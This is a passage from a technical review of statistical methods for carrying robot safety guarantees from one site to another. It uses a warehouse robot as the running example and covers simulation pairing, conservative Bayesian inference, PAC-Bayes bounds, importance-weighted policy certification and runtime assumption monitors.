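Suppose the warehouse robot's detector missed 10 of 1,000 workers between four and six metres away at site A. The 95% range for its miss rate is 0.48% to 1.83%. If the detector misses 5 of 500 at site B, $c_s$ is about 86%. With 50 misses in 5,000 images, $c_s$ would be above 99.9%, although the observed miss rate is the same. With 20 misses in 500, $c_s$ would be below 0.1%, and the company could not reuse the proof. A lack of data lowers $c_s$, so the method does not approve a site simply because it has had little testing.

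Peper and colleagues tested the check on a simulated vehicle that drives to a target whose position it can only estimate. They divided its area into 576 squares and collected 200 estimates in each. In four tests without a shift, the median of $c_s$ over all squares was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments where the estimates were consistently off to one side, the median was zero, and the vehicle succeeded in between 2.5% and 50.5% of runs. These shifts were large enough to notice without statistics. The researchers left out smaller ones because they could not determine whether those lay inside the ranges.

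The reported figure is a median because a few squares with little data would otherwise dominate the result. But the median can be 78% even if the value is zero in almost half the squares. If glare blinds the warehouse robot's camera in one corner, the median will hardly change.

The theorem requires the error rates in all the squares to lie inside their ranges simultaneously. The method updates each square separately, so the probability of this is the product of the individual probabilities $c_s$. Even if $c_s$ were 99% in each of the 576 squares, the product would be only 0.3%. Wider ranges would raise this probability, but the verifier would have to allow for worse error rates, and the proved probability of safety would fall. Ranges also do not account for lasting glare, because the model still draws a fresh reading at every step.

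### Image generators

Another approach keeps the images. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, train a neural network to generate the image that a camera would take. The generator $G(s,z)$ receives the vehicle's state $s$ and a list of numbers $z$ that stands for everything else, such as lighting and road texture. The guarantee rests on one assumption about fidelity. For every state and all surroundings $\omega$, some choice of $z$ must produce an image within a distance $\epsilon$ of the real image $I(s,\omega)$:

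$$\sup_{s,\omega}\ \inf_{z}\ \lVert I(s,\omega)-G(s,z)\rVert\le\epsilon$$

If this holds, a verifier can cover all real images by covering every image within $\epsilon$ of a generated one. Ma and colleagues do this for a random sample of $N$ starting states. If the verifier proves that a share $v$ of them is safe, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the probability of a safe run is at least

$$v-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

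They used 2,000 starting states and 95% confidence, so the square-root term subtracts about 3 percentage points. Even if the verifier proved every state safe, the formula would only limit the failure rate to about 3%, 15 times the warehouse robot's allowance. The earlier formula for test runs with no failures easily lowers this limit to 0.15% for the same 2,000 states.

The fidelity assumption is harder to establish. Ma and colleagues searched for the best $z$ for each image in a test set and reported the average error, which fell as they allowed more numbers in $z$. But the assumption concerns the worst image, and an average can hide a large error on a single image. Their generators for road and taxiway images also produce only 8 by 16 grey pixels. If a distant worker fills one pixel and the generator leaves the worker out, the omission adds at most 1/128, or about 0.008, to the image's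 mean squared error when pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

Researchers retrained a generator from a driving simulator on 400 hand-labelled real images for a physical model car in a miniature city. A company could do the same at site B and then test the generator on another 400 images from there. If all of them lay within $\epsilon$, the company could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.75% of images at site B fall outside it, but the theorem requires that none do.

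Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, object that nobody can guarantee how well a generator matches reality. They train a simpler controller to imitate the original using the machine's exact position and speed instead of an image. A verification tool can compute a reachable tube for this simpler controller. They then run both controllers from the same random starts, use conformal prediction to bound how far they differ, and widen the tube accordingly.

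This replaces the generator's unknown error with a difference that engineers can measure. To measure it, they need a test facility where they know the machine's true state whenever its camera takes an image. The method also assumes that the same state always produces the same image, which is not true in a warehouse with windows, where daylight changes. Geng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated control problems, including a pendulum and a cart that balances a pole.

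### Passing errors through a chain of components

Different suppliers may have tested a machine's camera and its other parts separately. Reeb, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation*, calculate a limit on the whole system's failure probability from a simulation and separate measurements of each real component, without needing to test the complete system.

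They measure differences between distributions with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of smooth functions and which engineers can estimate from samples. The calculation begins with a limit on the difference between the real inputs and the simulated ones. For each component, the engineers have a list of measured inputs and outputs. They search for the weights $a$ on this list that make its outputs differ most from the simulated outputs while keeping its inputs within the limit:

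$$B_{\text{out}}=\max_a\ D\big(p_a^{\text{out}},\hat p^{\,\text{out}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D\big(p_a^{\text{in}},\hat p^{\,\text{in}}\big)\le B_{\text{in}}$$

Here $\hat p$ denotes the simulated distributions and $D$ is the discrepancy. The result $B_{\text{out}}$ becomes the input limit for the next component. At the end of the chain, a similar search finds the highest failure probability compatible with the last limit.

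For example, the warehouse robot's chain might run from the camera through the person detector and the planner to the brakes. If site B has different lighting, the input limit for the camera rises, and the calculation carries that effect through the chain to the probability of a collision.

Reeb and colleagues tested this on eight mathematical problems from the engineering literature, three with one component and five with several. They set the true failure probability to 1% in each. They compared their limit with a 95% Clopper–Pearson limit based on simulated runs alone, the method that gave 0.092% for the warehouse robot. Each row of the table covers 40 runs.

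| Simulation | Average limits of the chain method | Chain limit too low | Clopper–Pearson limit too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct inputs, correct models | 1% to 36% | 5% of runs | 0% of runs |
| Correct inputs, wrong models | 2% to 36% | 0% | 22.5% |
| Wrong inputs, correct models | 13% to 93% | 0% | 67.5% |
| Wrong inputs, wrong models | 14% to 93% | 0% | 67.5% |

When the inputs were wrong, as they would be after a move, the ordinary limit was below the true failure rate in two thirds of the runs. The chain method's limits were never too low in those runs, but they were 13 to 93 times the true rate. Reeb and colleagues acknowledge that safety-critical applications usually need lower values, and suggest using the result as a check before expensive real-world tests.

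The proof requires the measured inputs to cover everything the component will receive, including images with glare. The method also does not allow feedback loops, which arise when, for example, a robot brakes late and this changes its view in the next image. The researchers leave this case to future work.

### What the company has to measure again

The methods differ in how much of the work at site A remains useful at site B.

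| Method | What the company can reuse | What it must measure at site B |
|---|---|---|
| One error model per condition (Watson and colleagues) | Models of conditions that also occur at site B, in any order | Readings for each new condition, and a check of the old models |
| Ranges of error rates (Peper and colleagues) | The whole proof, if the new error rates lie inside the ranges | Readings in every state |
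| Image generator (Ma and colleagues) | The proof, if the generator can reproduce images from site B | Images from the whole site, to test the generator or retrain it and repeat the proof |
| Simple imitating controller (Geng and colleagues) | The reachable tube of the simple controller | The difference between the two controllers |
| Chain of components (Reeb and colleagues) | Measurements of components that cover their new inputs | A sample of the new inputs, and any component that the old measurements do not cover |

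For the first three methods, the company needs many images and has to know the true state behind each one, such as how far away the worker was. If it wants 1,000 images for each combination of 20 distance bands and two kinds of lighting, it needs 40,000. A camera taking ten images per second records that many in 67 minutes, but successive images are nearly identical and tend to share the same errors.

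If each encounter with a worker provides one independent image per distance band, the company needs 1,000 encounters in each kind of lighting, or 2,000 in all. Bounding the failure rate directly would take fewer, about 1,500 runs without a failure. But the images are safer to collect, because a person can push the robot around the warehouse with its motors switched off.

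## How much testing does the new environment need?

If the company uses none of its evidence from site A, it needs 1,497 independent runs at site B without a collision to show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate there is below 0.2%. This follows from the zero-failure rule, because at a failure rate of 0.2% the probability of that many runs without a collision is $0.998^{1497}$, just under 0.05.

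A robot that is much better than required can still fail this test. With a true failure rate of 0.04%, it has only a 55% chance of completing 1,497 runs without a collision. The company can make a pass more likely by planning a longer test that allows a few collisions:

| Collisions allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing with a true failure rate of 0.04% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,497 | 55% |
| 1 | about 2,370 | 75% |
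| 3 | about 3,880 | 93% |

The team has to choose the number of runs and the number of collisions it will allow before testing starts. Suppose it plans 1,497 runs with no collisions allowed, has one collision and then extends the test to 2,370 runs with one allowed. A robot whose failure rate is exactly 0.2% now has two opportunities to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

The runs also put workers at risk. A robot that fails in 1% of runs would cause about 15 collisions in such a test. A supervisor with a stop button can prevent most of them, but the company must then count every intervention as a collision unless it can show that the robot would have stopped by itself.

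### Pairing simulation with real trials

Suppose the company builds a simulator of site B but doesn't know how accurate it is. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a small number of scenarios both in reality and in simulation, and many more in simulation alone. Their method, SureSim, applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines many cheap predictions with a few true measurements. Let $Y_i$ and $G_i$ be the real and simulated outcomes of paired scenario $i$, and let $G'_j$ be the outcome of an additional simulated scenario. With $n$ pairs and $k$ additional simulations, the estimate is

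$$\hat r=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}G'_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-G_i\big)$$

The first term estimates the simulated failure rate, and the second estimates the difference between the real rate and the simulated one. Their sum is correct on average even if the simulator is badly wrong, as long as all the scenarios come from site B's distribution.

The simulator's quality determines how precise the estimate is. If $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_G$ are the standard deviations of the two outcomes and $\rho$ is their correlation, the variance of the estimate is

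$$\frac{\sigma_G^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_G^2-2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_G}{n}$$

With unlimited simulation, the first term disappears. If the two standard deviations are equal, the second becomes $2(1-\rho)\,\sigma_Y^2/n$, compared with $\sigma_Y^2/n$ for real trials alone. Pairing then reduces the variance only if the correlation is above one half, and doubles it if there is no correlation.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, avoid this harm by multiplying the simulated outcomes by a weight. With the best weight, the variance is

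$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

This variance is never larger than the variance from real trials alone, but a weak correlation barely reduces it. A correlation of 0.5 can reduce the number of real trials needed by at most 25%, and a correlation of 0.9 can reduce it by at most 81%.

The test used recorded drives, which a simulator reconstructed scene by scene. The correlation between real and simulated values of the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections was above 0.9. Pairing 138 real drives with their simulations and adding 781 further simulations cut the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Reaching the same precision without simulation would have taken about 800 real drives.

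For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation between simulated and real error was only 0.07, and 200 pairs with 400 extra simulations cut the variance by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to about 0.6, but training used up 40 to 50 of the pairs, and the variance fell by only 6%. They equate this with 38% more real tests, but variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so about 6% more would have given the same reduction.

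Badithela and colleagues used a real robot arm to pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they scored how well it handled the other objects on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. At 90% confidence, 60 real trials alone gave an interval 0.187 wide for the average score, and adding 700 simulations narrowed it to 0.16. Reaching that width without simulations would have taken more real trials, so the simulations reduced the number needed by more than 25%.

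The second policy was $\pi_0$, a general-purpose robot model retrained on seven objects. With four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved over 20% of the trials. Without the fourth position, which was harder than the others, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method saved no trials. The simulator's results distinguished the hard position from the easy ones, but did not predict which objects the robot would drop from the easy positions.

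A simulator can therefore be good at comparing policies and still be useless for pairing. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared the real and predicted success rates of six robot policies, each over the same 90 sessions. The correlation was 0.983, but it was calculated across six averages, and the paired estimate needs the simulator to predict individual scenarios correctly. Even a perfect simulator may not be able to do this, because a real robot can succeed and then fail from what looks like the same start. To reduce this noise, Badithela and colleagues averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions around each real start.

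Badithela and colleagues' confidence intervals are valid for any number of trials. *Sim2Val* computes its intervals from an estimated variance, which can be too small when there are few pairs. When Badithela and colleagues tested the *Sim2Val* approach with one simulator standing in for reality, its intervals contained the true value less often as they added simulations.

### Why pairing does little for rare collisions

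These experiments estimate averages of scores and distances, which vary from run to run. A collision rate is harder to estimate because both runs are safe in nearly every pair.

Suppose that unlimited simulation gives a collision rate of 0.04% for the robot at site B. That leaves the company 0.16 percentage points for scenarios in which the real robot collides and the simulated one does not. To show with 95% confidence that such scenarios are rarer than 0.16%, the company needs about 1,870 paired runs in which none occurs. Without the simulator, it would need only 1,497 runs.

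The correlation is also nearly impossible to measure here. If real and simulated collisions are equally rare, it is roughly the share of real collisions that the simulator reproduces in the same scenario. To estimate this share, the company would first need a number of real collisions. *Sim2Val* covers only average performance and leaves measures of extreme risk to future work. For the warehouse robot, pairing could give a precise estimate of the average clearance from workers, but the company could learn little from that average about the one run in a thousand with no clearance.

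Test results from the old site can also improve such an estimate. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy on recordings from the United States and estimated its average error in Germany, measured as the distance between its planned position and the recorded one after three seconds. They trained a neural network on the American test results to predict this error from the scene, adapted it with some German results, and used its predictions in place of the simulator's. The estimate's variance was 15% to 20% lower than with the German tests alone.

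The American data cannot bias this estimate, because both averages in it use only German scenes. If the network's predictions for the German scenes are wrong, the correction term removes the error on average. To use this method, the company would still need scenes from site B, but most of them can be recordings in which the robot never moved. The German study used about 87,000 such recordings.

### Test profiles and operational profiles

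Software engineers have long faced a similar problem when a program is used under a different mix of inputs from the one it was tested under. They call the mix in testing the test profile and the mix in use the operational profile, which corresponds to the scenario distribution here. Old test records can still support a claim about a new operational profile if they are sorted by type of scenario.

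Let $b_i$ be the probability of scenario type $i$ at site B, $n_i$ the number of clean real runs of that type on record, and $q_i$ its failure rate, which we assume to be the same at both sites. The new failure rate is $r_B=\sum b_i q_i$, and the probability of a clean record is at most $e^{-\sum n_i q_i}$. Since every $n_i$ is at least $b_i$ times the smallest ratio $n_j/b_j$, a high $r_B$ would make a clean record improbable. At 95% confidence,

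$$r_B\le 3\,\max_i\frac{b_i}{n_i}$$

Suppose the company has 3,000 clean real runs at site A, of which 30 included a worker stepping out from a blind corner. These encounters make up 2.5% of scenarios at site B. The limit is then $3\times0.025/30$, or 0.25%, which is too high. Eight more clean blind-corner runs would lower it to just under 0.2%, because the record already contains more than enough runs without such an encounter. The company could stage the eight runs at site A.

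This limit, like a bound based on a shift in only a few variables, assumes that runs of the same type fail equally often at both sites. Narrower types make the assumption more plausible but leave fewer old runs in each. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives an example of a narrow type: signalled city intersections, by day, in dry weather, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with one version of the software.

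### Conservative Bayesian inference

Unlike the zero-failure rule, Bayesian inference takes into account why engineers expected the robot to be safe before they tested it. It starts with a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. The result is the probability that the failure rate is below the requirement. This is a different quantity from the confidence in the zero-failure rule, even when both are 95%.

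When few or no failures have been recorded, the amount of testing needed depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a complete one. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) therefore ask the assessor for only a few beliefs. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, finds the prior that gives the lowest confidence in the claim among all those that fit these beliefs.

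Suppose the assessor believes with probability $g$ that the robot meets a design goal $\varepsilon$, which is stricter than the required threshold $\theta$. After $n$ clean runs, the worst prior puts probability $g$ on a failure rate of exactly $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $\theta$. The probability that the robot meets the requirement is then at least

$$\frac{g\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{g\,(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-g)\,(1-\theta)^n}$$

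Suppose the goal for the warehouse robot is a failure rate of 0.02%, a tenth of the permitted rate. An assessor who is 90% sure before testing that the robot meets this goal needs 415 clean runs to be 95% sure that it is within the permitted rate. An assessor who is 10% sure needs about 2,850, nearly twice as many as under the zero-failure rule. Zhao and colleagues give similar ratios for driverless cars. The zero-failure rule requires 275 million miles without a death to show that a car is as safe as a human driver in deaths per mile. With a goal of one hundredth of the human rate, their method requires 69 million miles if the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets the goal, and 476 million if the assessor is 10% sure.

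They extend the method to a car that moves from one city to another. The assessor now states a second probability $c$, that the failure rate in the new place is no higher than in the old one. After $n_A$ clean runs at the old site and $n_B$ at the new one, the worst prior considers three possibilities: both sites meet the goal, both just miss the requirement, or the old site is almost perfectly safe while the new one just misses it. If we treat the robot as perfect at site A in the last case, the probability that site B meets the requirement is at least

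$$\frac{(g+c-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B}}{(g+c-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B}+(1-g)(1-\theta)^{n_A+n_B}+(1-c)(1-\theta)^{n_B}}$$

If $g+c$ is at most 1, the method gives no confidence. The table applies the formula to the warehouse robot, again with $g=0.9$ and a goal of 0.02%, and lists the number of clean runs needed at site B, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Clean runs at site A | 99% sure that B is no worse | 80% sure that B is no worse |
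|---|---|---|
| 0 | 470 | 1,160 |
| 415 | 120 | 1,090 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 1,270 |
| 10,000 | 250 | 2,050 |

If a company is 99% confident that site B is at least as safe as site A, 3,000 clean runs at site A remove the need for any testing at site B. But after 10,000 clean runs, testing at site B becomes necessary again. A robot that fails in 0.02% of runs would complete 10,000 without a failure only about 14% of the time, so such a record suggests that the robot is nearly perfect at site A. In the worst prior, that is the case in which site B misses the requirement. A company with an excellent record at its old site therefore has less reason to assume that the new site is at least as safe.

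Zhao and colleagues found the same effect for cars. After 69 million miles without a death in the old city, the company needs no miles in the new one if it is certain that the new city is no worse. If it is 99% sure, it needs 19 million miles, and if it is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. That is more than the 69 million it would need if it ignored the old city and started out 90% sure that the car meets its goal in the new one. They explain that the two calculations start from different beliefs. A belief about the new city itself reduces the required testing more than a belief that the new city is no worse than the old one.

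The source of these beliefs therefore matters a lot. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the 90% on the record of similar systems, or on the verification of a simple backup system that can stop the car. A warehouse company may find few comparable moves to support its 99%, and if it can justify only 80%, it needs about a thousand more runs. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use the same type of reasoning in their earlier study of winter and summer driving.

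A single failure can remove the advantage of a strong prior belief. To support a limit of about four deaths per billion miles after one death, Zhao and colleagues' method needs 3.9 billion miles at 90% prior belief, compared with 1.15 billion for a prior that treats all rates as equally likely.

They also warn that a conservative prior for one question can be too optimistic for another. The prior that gives the lowest confidence that a threshold is met differs from the one that gives the highest expected number of failures, so an assessor has to search for the most conservative prior separately for each question.

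Incomplete records cause further problems. A log might show that a safety monitor made four errors, but not whether it stopped the robot needlessly or failed to stop it. Salako and Muhammad show that even an attempt to use such a log cautiously can give dangerously optimistic results. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that a failure-free record is weaker evidence when assessors doubt that their test runs were independent.

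The company could expand the robot's use in stages instead of demanding all the evidence before work starts. Salako and Muhammad describe Bishop and colleagues' confidence bootstrapping, in which clean operation so far gives a lower limit on the chance that a limited period ahead will also be clean. The first stage exposes few people, and each clean stage supports a longer one. Expanding in stages limits the harm from a bad robot but does not reduce the total evidence needed for the 0.2% claim.

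### Training across many environments

A company that serves many warehouses could look for a guarantee that covers new ones in advance. PAC-Bayes theory ("probably approximately correct" learning with a prior) provides such a guarantee for a policy trained in $N$ environments drawn at random. It applies to a distribution over policies, from which the robot draws one at the start. Engineers fix a distribution $P$ before they see the $N$ environments, and training turns it into another distribution $Q$. In a common form of the bound, with confidence $1-\delta$,

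$$r_{\text{new}}\le\hat r_{\text{train}}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\!\big(2\sqrt N/\delta\big)}{2N}}$$

$\hat r_{\text{train}}$ is the average failure rate in the training environments, and $r_{\text{new}}$ is the expected rate in new ones. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training moved the distribution. The bound increases with KL because a policy that has adapted closely to its training environments may have done well only because it memorised them.

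Hsu, Ren and colleagues apply this bound to a robot that navigates indoors by camera in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (2023). They first train the robot in simulation across a wide variety of random environments to produce $P$. They then refine it in a "Lab" stage, using environments similar to those where it will work, to produce $Q$ and the guarantee. The robot has one policy for reaching its goal and a backup policy that takes over when a learned safety measure predicts that the proposed action would lead to an unavoidable collision.

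The robot had between 4% and 77% fewer safety violations than with earlier methods for safe learning, depending on the setting. Adding the backup policy also improved the PAC-Bayes bounds on performance and safety by 40%. Hsu and colleagues then checked the guarantees with a real four-legged robot in indoor spaces.

The bound needs many environments to reach a limit of 0.2%. With 1,000 environments, 95% confidence and no failures in training, the square-root term is 6 percentage points even if training did not move the distribution. A sharper version of the bound for policies with no training failures needs about 3,900 environments in that case, plus roughly 500 more for each unit of KL. If the company kept its test environments separate from its training ones, 1,497 runs without a failure, each in a different environment, would be enough. The benefit of PAC-Bayes is that the same environments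 can be used for both training and the guarantee.

The theorem assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as those in the Lab stage. If the company trains in small warehouses with concrete floors, the bound doesn't cover a large warehouse with a polished floor. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over environments, so a robot that always fails in one warehouse out of 500 can still meet a 0.2% failure limit.

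### Certifying a new policy from an old policy's runs

The company may already have a slow but safe policy working at site B and want to replace it with a faster one trained in simulation. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents a method called Dejavu for deciding whether the switch is safe. Dejavu tests the new policy (the candidate) using only runs of the old one (the baseline), so the candidate doesn't control the real machine until it has passed.

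The method relies on importance weights, which work like density ratios between policies instead of sites. Both policies must choose at random among several actions. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its start, of each action and of each resulting change in the surroundings. For a given run at site B, the start and the changes in the surroundings have the same probabilities whichever policy chose the actions. They cancel in the ratio, leaving

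$$\rho_{0:t}=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

where $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the baseline's and the candidate's probabilities of taking action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. If the baseline slows down near a corner half the time and the candidate would do so a quarter of the time, a step in which the baseline slowed down gets a weight of 0.5. When the engineers multiply the costs in the baseline's runs by these weights, the average equals the candidate's expected cost at site B. The formula contains no simulator, so a bad simulator can produce candidates that fail the test, but it cannot make an unsafe one pass more easily.

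### A bound that allows early looks at the data

Dejavu checks the data repeatedly and stops as soon as the candidate passes. To make this legitimate, it uses a betting method that avoids the error in the earlier example of the extended test. Suppose that the true average cost is $m$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and somebody bets repeatedly that it is lower. The gambler starts with a capital of 1, and after each run with cost $Y$ the capital is multiplied by

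$$1+\lambda\,(m-Y)$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, chosen before the run. If the average really is $m$, the bets are fair and the capital does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then says that the chance of it ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however often anyone checks. If the capital reaches 20 in bets against an average of 0.2%, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the average is lower.

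In an ordinary test of the warehouse robot, a collision scores 1 and a clean run scores 0. With the largest possible bet, the capital reaches 20 after 1,497 clean runs, the same number the zero-failure rule requires, but a single collision permanently reduces it to zero. Dejavu limits the bet to half that size. The robot then needs about 3,000 clean runs, and each collision halves the capital, which takes about 690 further clean runs to restore. The test is longer, but the company can stop or continue it whenever it likes.

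Importance weights make the test even longer, because one failed run with a large weight could change the average. Dejavu caps the cumulative weight at a fixed value, about 2.7 in the experiments. The range of possible weighted results is then 2.7 times as wide, and even a candidate that never fails needs about 8,100 baseline runs to show a failure rate below 0.2%. These runs are ordinary work by a policy that is already safe, so they add no new danger. At 500 runs a day, they take a little over two weeks.

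### An error budget for endless updates

A company that updates its policy every month will eventually approve an unsafe one if each test has a 5% chance of error. Tangri and Calliess therefore fix a total error probability $\alpha$ for the life of the system and divide it among the tests. In the simplest version, test number $k$, counting from 0, may use

$$\frac{\alpha}{(k+1)(k+2)}$$

The shares are a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on of $\alpha$, and they add up to $\alpha$. With a total of 5%, the tenth test's share is only 0.045%. The number of clean runs a test needs grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by its share, so the tenth test takes only about twice as many as the first.

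Dejavu wastes less of the budget than this version. When a candidate passes, its share goes to the next test. When one fails, the method reuses the baseline's runs to test the next candidate. This reuse is valid only if engineers do not train or choose any candidate using those runs or the results of earlier tests on them.

### Three benchmarks and four assumptions

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks: running on two legs under a speed limit, steering a robot to a goal without entering hazard areas, and moving across a small frozen lake while avoiding icy tiles. In each task, the "real" environment was a second simulator that was harder than the one used for training. On the lake, for example, a move succeeded half the time in training but only 30% to 40% of the time in the "real" version. They repeated each experiment 20 times with a total permitted error of 10%, including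 2.5% for the starting policy.

Dejavu kept unsafe deployments within this limit in all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. An older method that fixes the amount of data before each test was also safe but hardly improved on the starting policy. Constrained policy optimization, which learns directly in the "real" environment, earned the most reward but frequently deployed policies that broke the cost limit. SPiDR, which trains in varied simulations with a penalty for uncertainty, was safe with no real data. But the researchers chose the size of its penalty by trying several values in the "real" environment and did not count those trials.

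Dejavu used an average of 8,000 to 9,600 "real" runs per experiment. Its limits applied to average cost and were much looser than the warehouse requirement. The runner, for example, was allowed to exceed its speed limit about 5% of the time, with later steps counting less.

The guarantee holds only if costs have a known maximum, the starting policy is safe, candidates are independent of the test data, and the cumulative weight never exceeds the cut-off. The last assumption did not hold exactly in the experiments. Cutting off weight makes a candidate look safer than it is, and on average 80% of the weight remained for the runner, 92% for the robot and 98% for the lake. If the loss were the same at every step, the runner's cost could be up to 20 higher than estimated under the paper's formula, although its limit was 5. The error is smaller if most of the loss comes late in a run, where costs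 count less. Separate test runs confirmed that the deployed policies were safe, which the proof alone does not establish.

The method also requires independent runs under fixed conditions. Tangri and Calliess leave systems that operate continuously or in changing surroundings to future work.

A company that has just arrived at site B will find the assumption of a safe starting policy the hardest to meet. It could begin with a very cautious policy, such as never exceeding half a metre per second, and show with 1,497 clean runs that this is safe. But those runs contain no evidence about a candidate that drives at 1.5 metres per second, because importance weights, like density ratios, cannot make up for data missing from the old records. Even when the two policies overlap, the importance weight of a 50-step run reaches the cut-off of 2.7 if the candidate is on average 2% more likely than the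 baseline to take each action. The company would have to raise the speed in many small increments, let each approved policy sometimes drive slightly faster than it needs to, and collect thousands of runs before the next increase.

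## Can a running system notice that its guarantee no longer applies?

A safety proof shows that a system is safe if certain assumptions hold. Many of these assumptions concern conditions the robot meets while it works, such as the grip of the floor, so the robot may be able to check them during operation and switch to a safe action, such as stopping, when one fails. A company could then use an old proof at a new site without first showing that every assumption always holds there. But it would need to know how often the check fails and whether the safe action is still safe.

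### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, develop this idea for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Their proof of its safety rests on six assumptions:

- **A1:** The vehicle is in a state for which the proof succeeded.
- **A2:** It moves as the model predicts, within a margin of error.
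- **A3:** The obstacle detector's distance error stays within a limit.
- **A4:** The errors in distance and heading relative to the pipeline stay within limits.
- **A5:** The detector misses no obstacles.
- **A6:** The detector reports no obstacles that aren't there.

They don't all matter at once. While the detector reports an obstacle, A5 is irrelevant, and while it reports none, A3 and A6 are. If $D$ means that the detector currently reports an obstacle, the proof applies when this formula is true:

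$$(\neg D\wedge A_1\wedge A_2\wedge A_4\wedge A_5)\ \vee\ (D\wedge A_1\wedge A_2\wedge A_3\wedge A_4\wedge A_6)$$

(The printed formula swaps A5 and A6, which contradicts the explanation beside it.) The vehicle may stay safe even when an assumption fails, so the probability that the formula is true is a lower bound on the probability of safety.

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, built and tested such monitors for two assumptions similar to A1 and A2. They used a detailed simulator in place of the real vehicle and a simpler model for the proof. The vehicle counted as safe if it stayed between 10 and 50 metres from the pipeline for the next 30 seconds.

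The first monitor tracks many possible positions and headings, weights them by how well they fit the sensor readings, and reports the share of the weight inside the region where the proof succeeded. The second checks whether the model could have produced the last four observations. To break the second assumption, the researchers gave one of the vehicle's fins a 33% chance of getting stuck.

The monitors' raw outputs are not reliable probabilities. A calibrated monitor is one whose assumption holds in 80% of the cases where it reports 80%. To get closer to this, the researchers replace each output $m$ by

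$$m'=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(c\,\ln\frac{m}{1-m}+d\big)}$$

and fit $c$ and $d$ to past cases in which they know whether the assumption held.

When both assumptions must hold, the combined confidence is the product $M_1M_2$. The guarantee for this rule has three conditions:

- Each monitor's confidence is within $e_1$ or $e_2$ of the true probability.
- Among cases with the same combined confidence, the two assumptions hold or fail independently.
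- Once we know a monitor's own output, the combined confidence tells us nothing more about its assumption.

If the product is $x$, and $x$ is at least as large as both errors, the two assumptions then hold together with probability at least

$$(x-e_1)(x-e_2)$$

With calibration errors of up to 0.1, a combined confidence of 90% guarantees a probability of only 64%. Even with perfectly calibrated monitors, it guarantees only 81%, because a product of 0.9 implies only that each factor is at least 0.9.

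If two assumptions must both hold and they share a cause of violation, multiplying their probabilities underestimates the chance that both hold, which is a safe error. Ruchkin and colleagues, however, call the independence condition conservative except when there is a shared cause. A shared cause is dangerous when only one of the two assumptions needs to hold, as with backup sensors. If two sensors each fail 1% of the time, independence implies that they fail together once in 10,000 cases, but if glare causes all the failures in both, they fail together once in 100.

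The researchers collected 194 runs and, for each of 20 random splits, calibrated the monitors on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The combined confidence differed from the actual share of safe outcomes by 10.7 percentage points on average, and by 34 points in the worst of ten confidence bands. In a random pair of one safe and one unsafe case, the combined confidence was higher for the safe one 82% of the time, compared with 80% for the first monitor alone. When the assumptions failed, the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time, so a broken assumption was a strong sign of danger in these runs.

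Another option, calibrating the monitors more cautiously, stopped the combined confidence from exceeding the share of safe outcomes in any band, but the average error rose to 31 points.

The warehouse robot needs a monitor that can distinguish a 99.8% chance of safety from a 99% chance, and an average error of 10.7 points is far too large for that. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors as an early warning instead of a final judgement. The calibration may also fail at site B, because in this test the monitor was calibrated on the same mix of conditions it was tested on.

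### Unfamiliar inputs and unsafe inputs

If a neural network interprets the camera images, engineers may not be able to list the assumptions it relies on. Many instead add a detector that raises an alarm when an image differs too much from the training images. Common detectors measure how unusual the network's internal features are, or how uncertain its output is.

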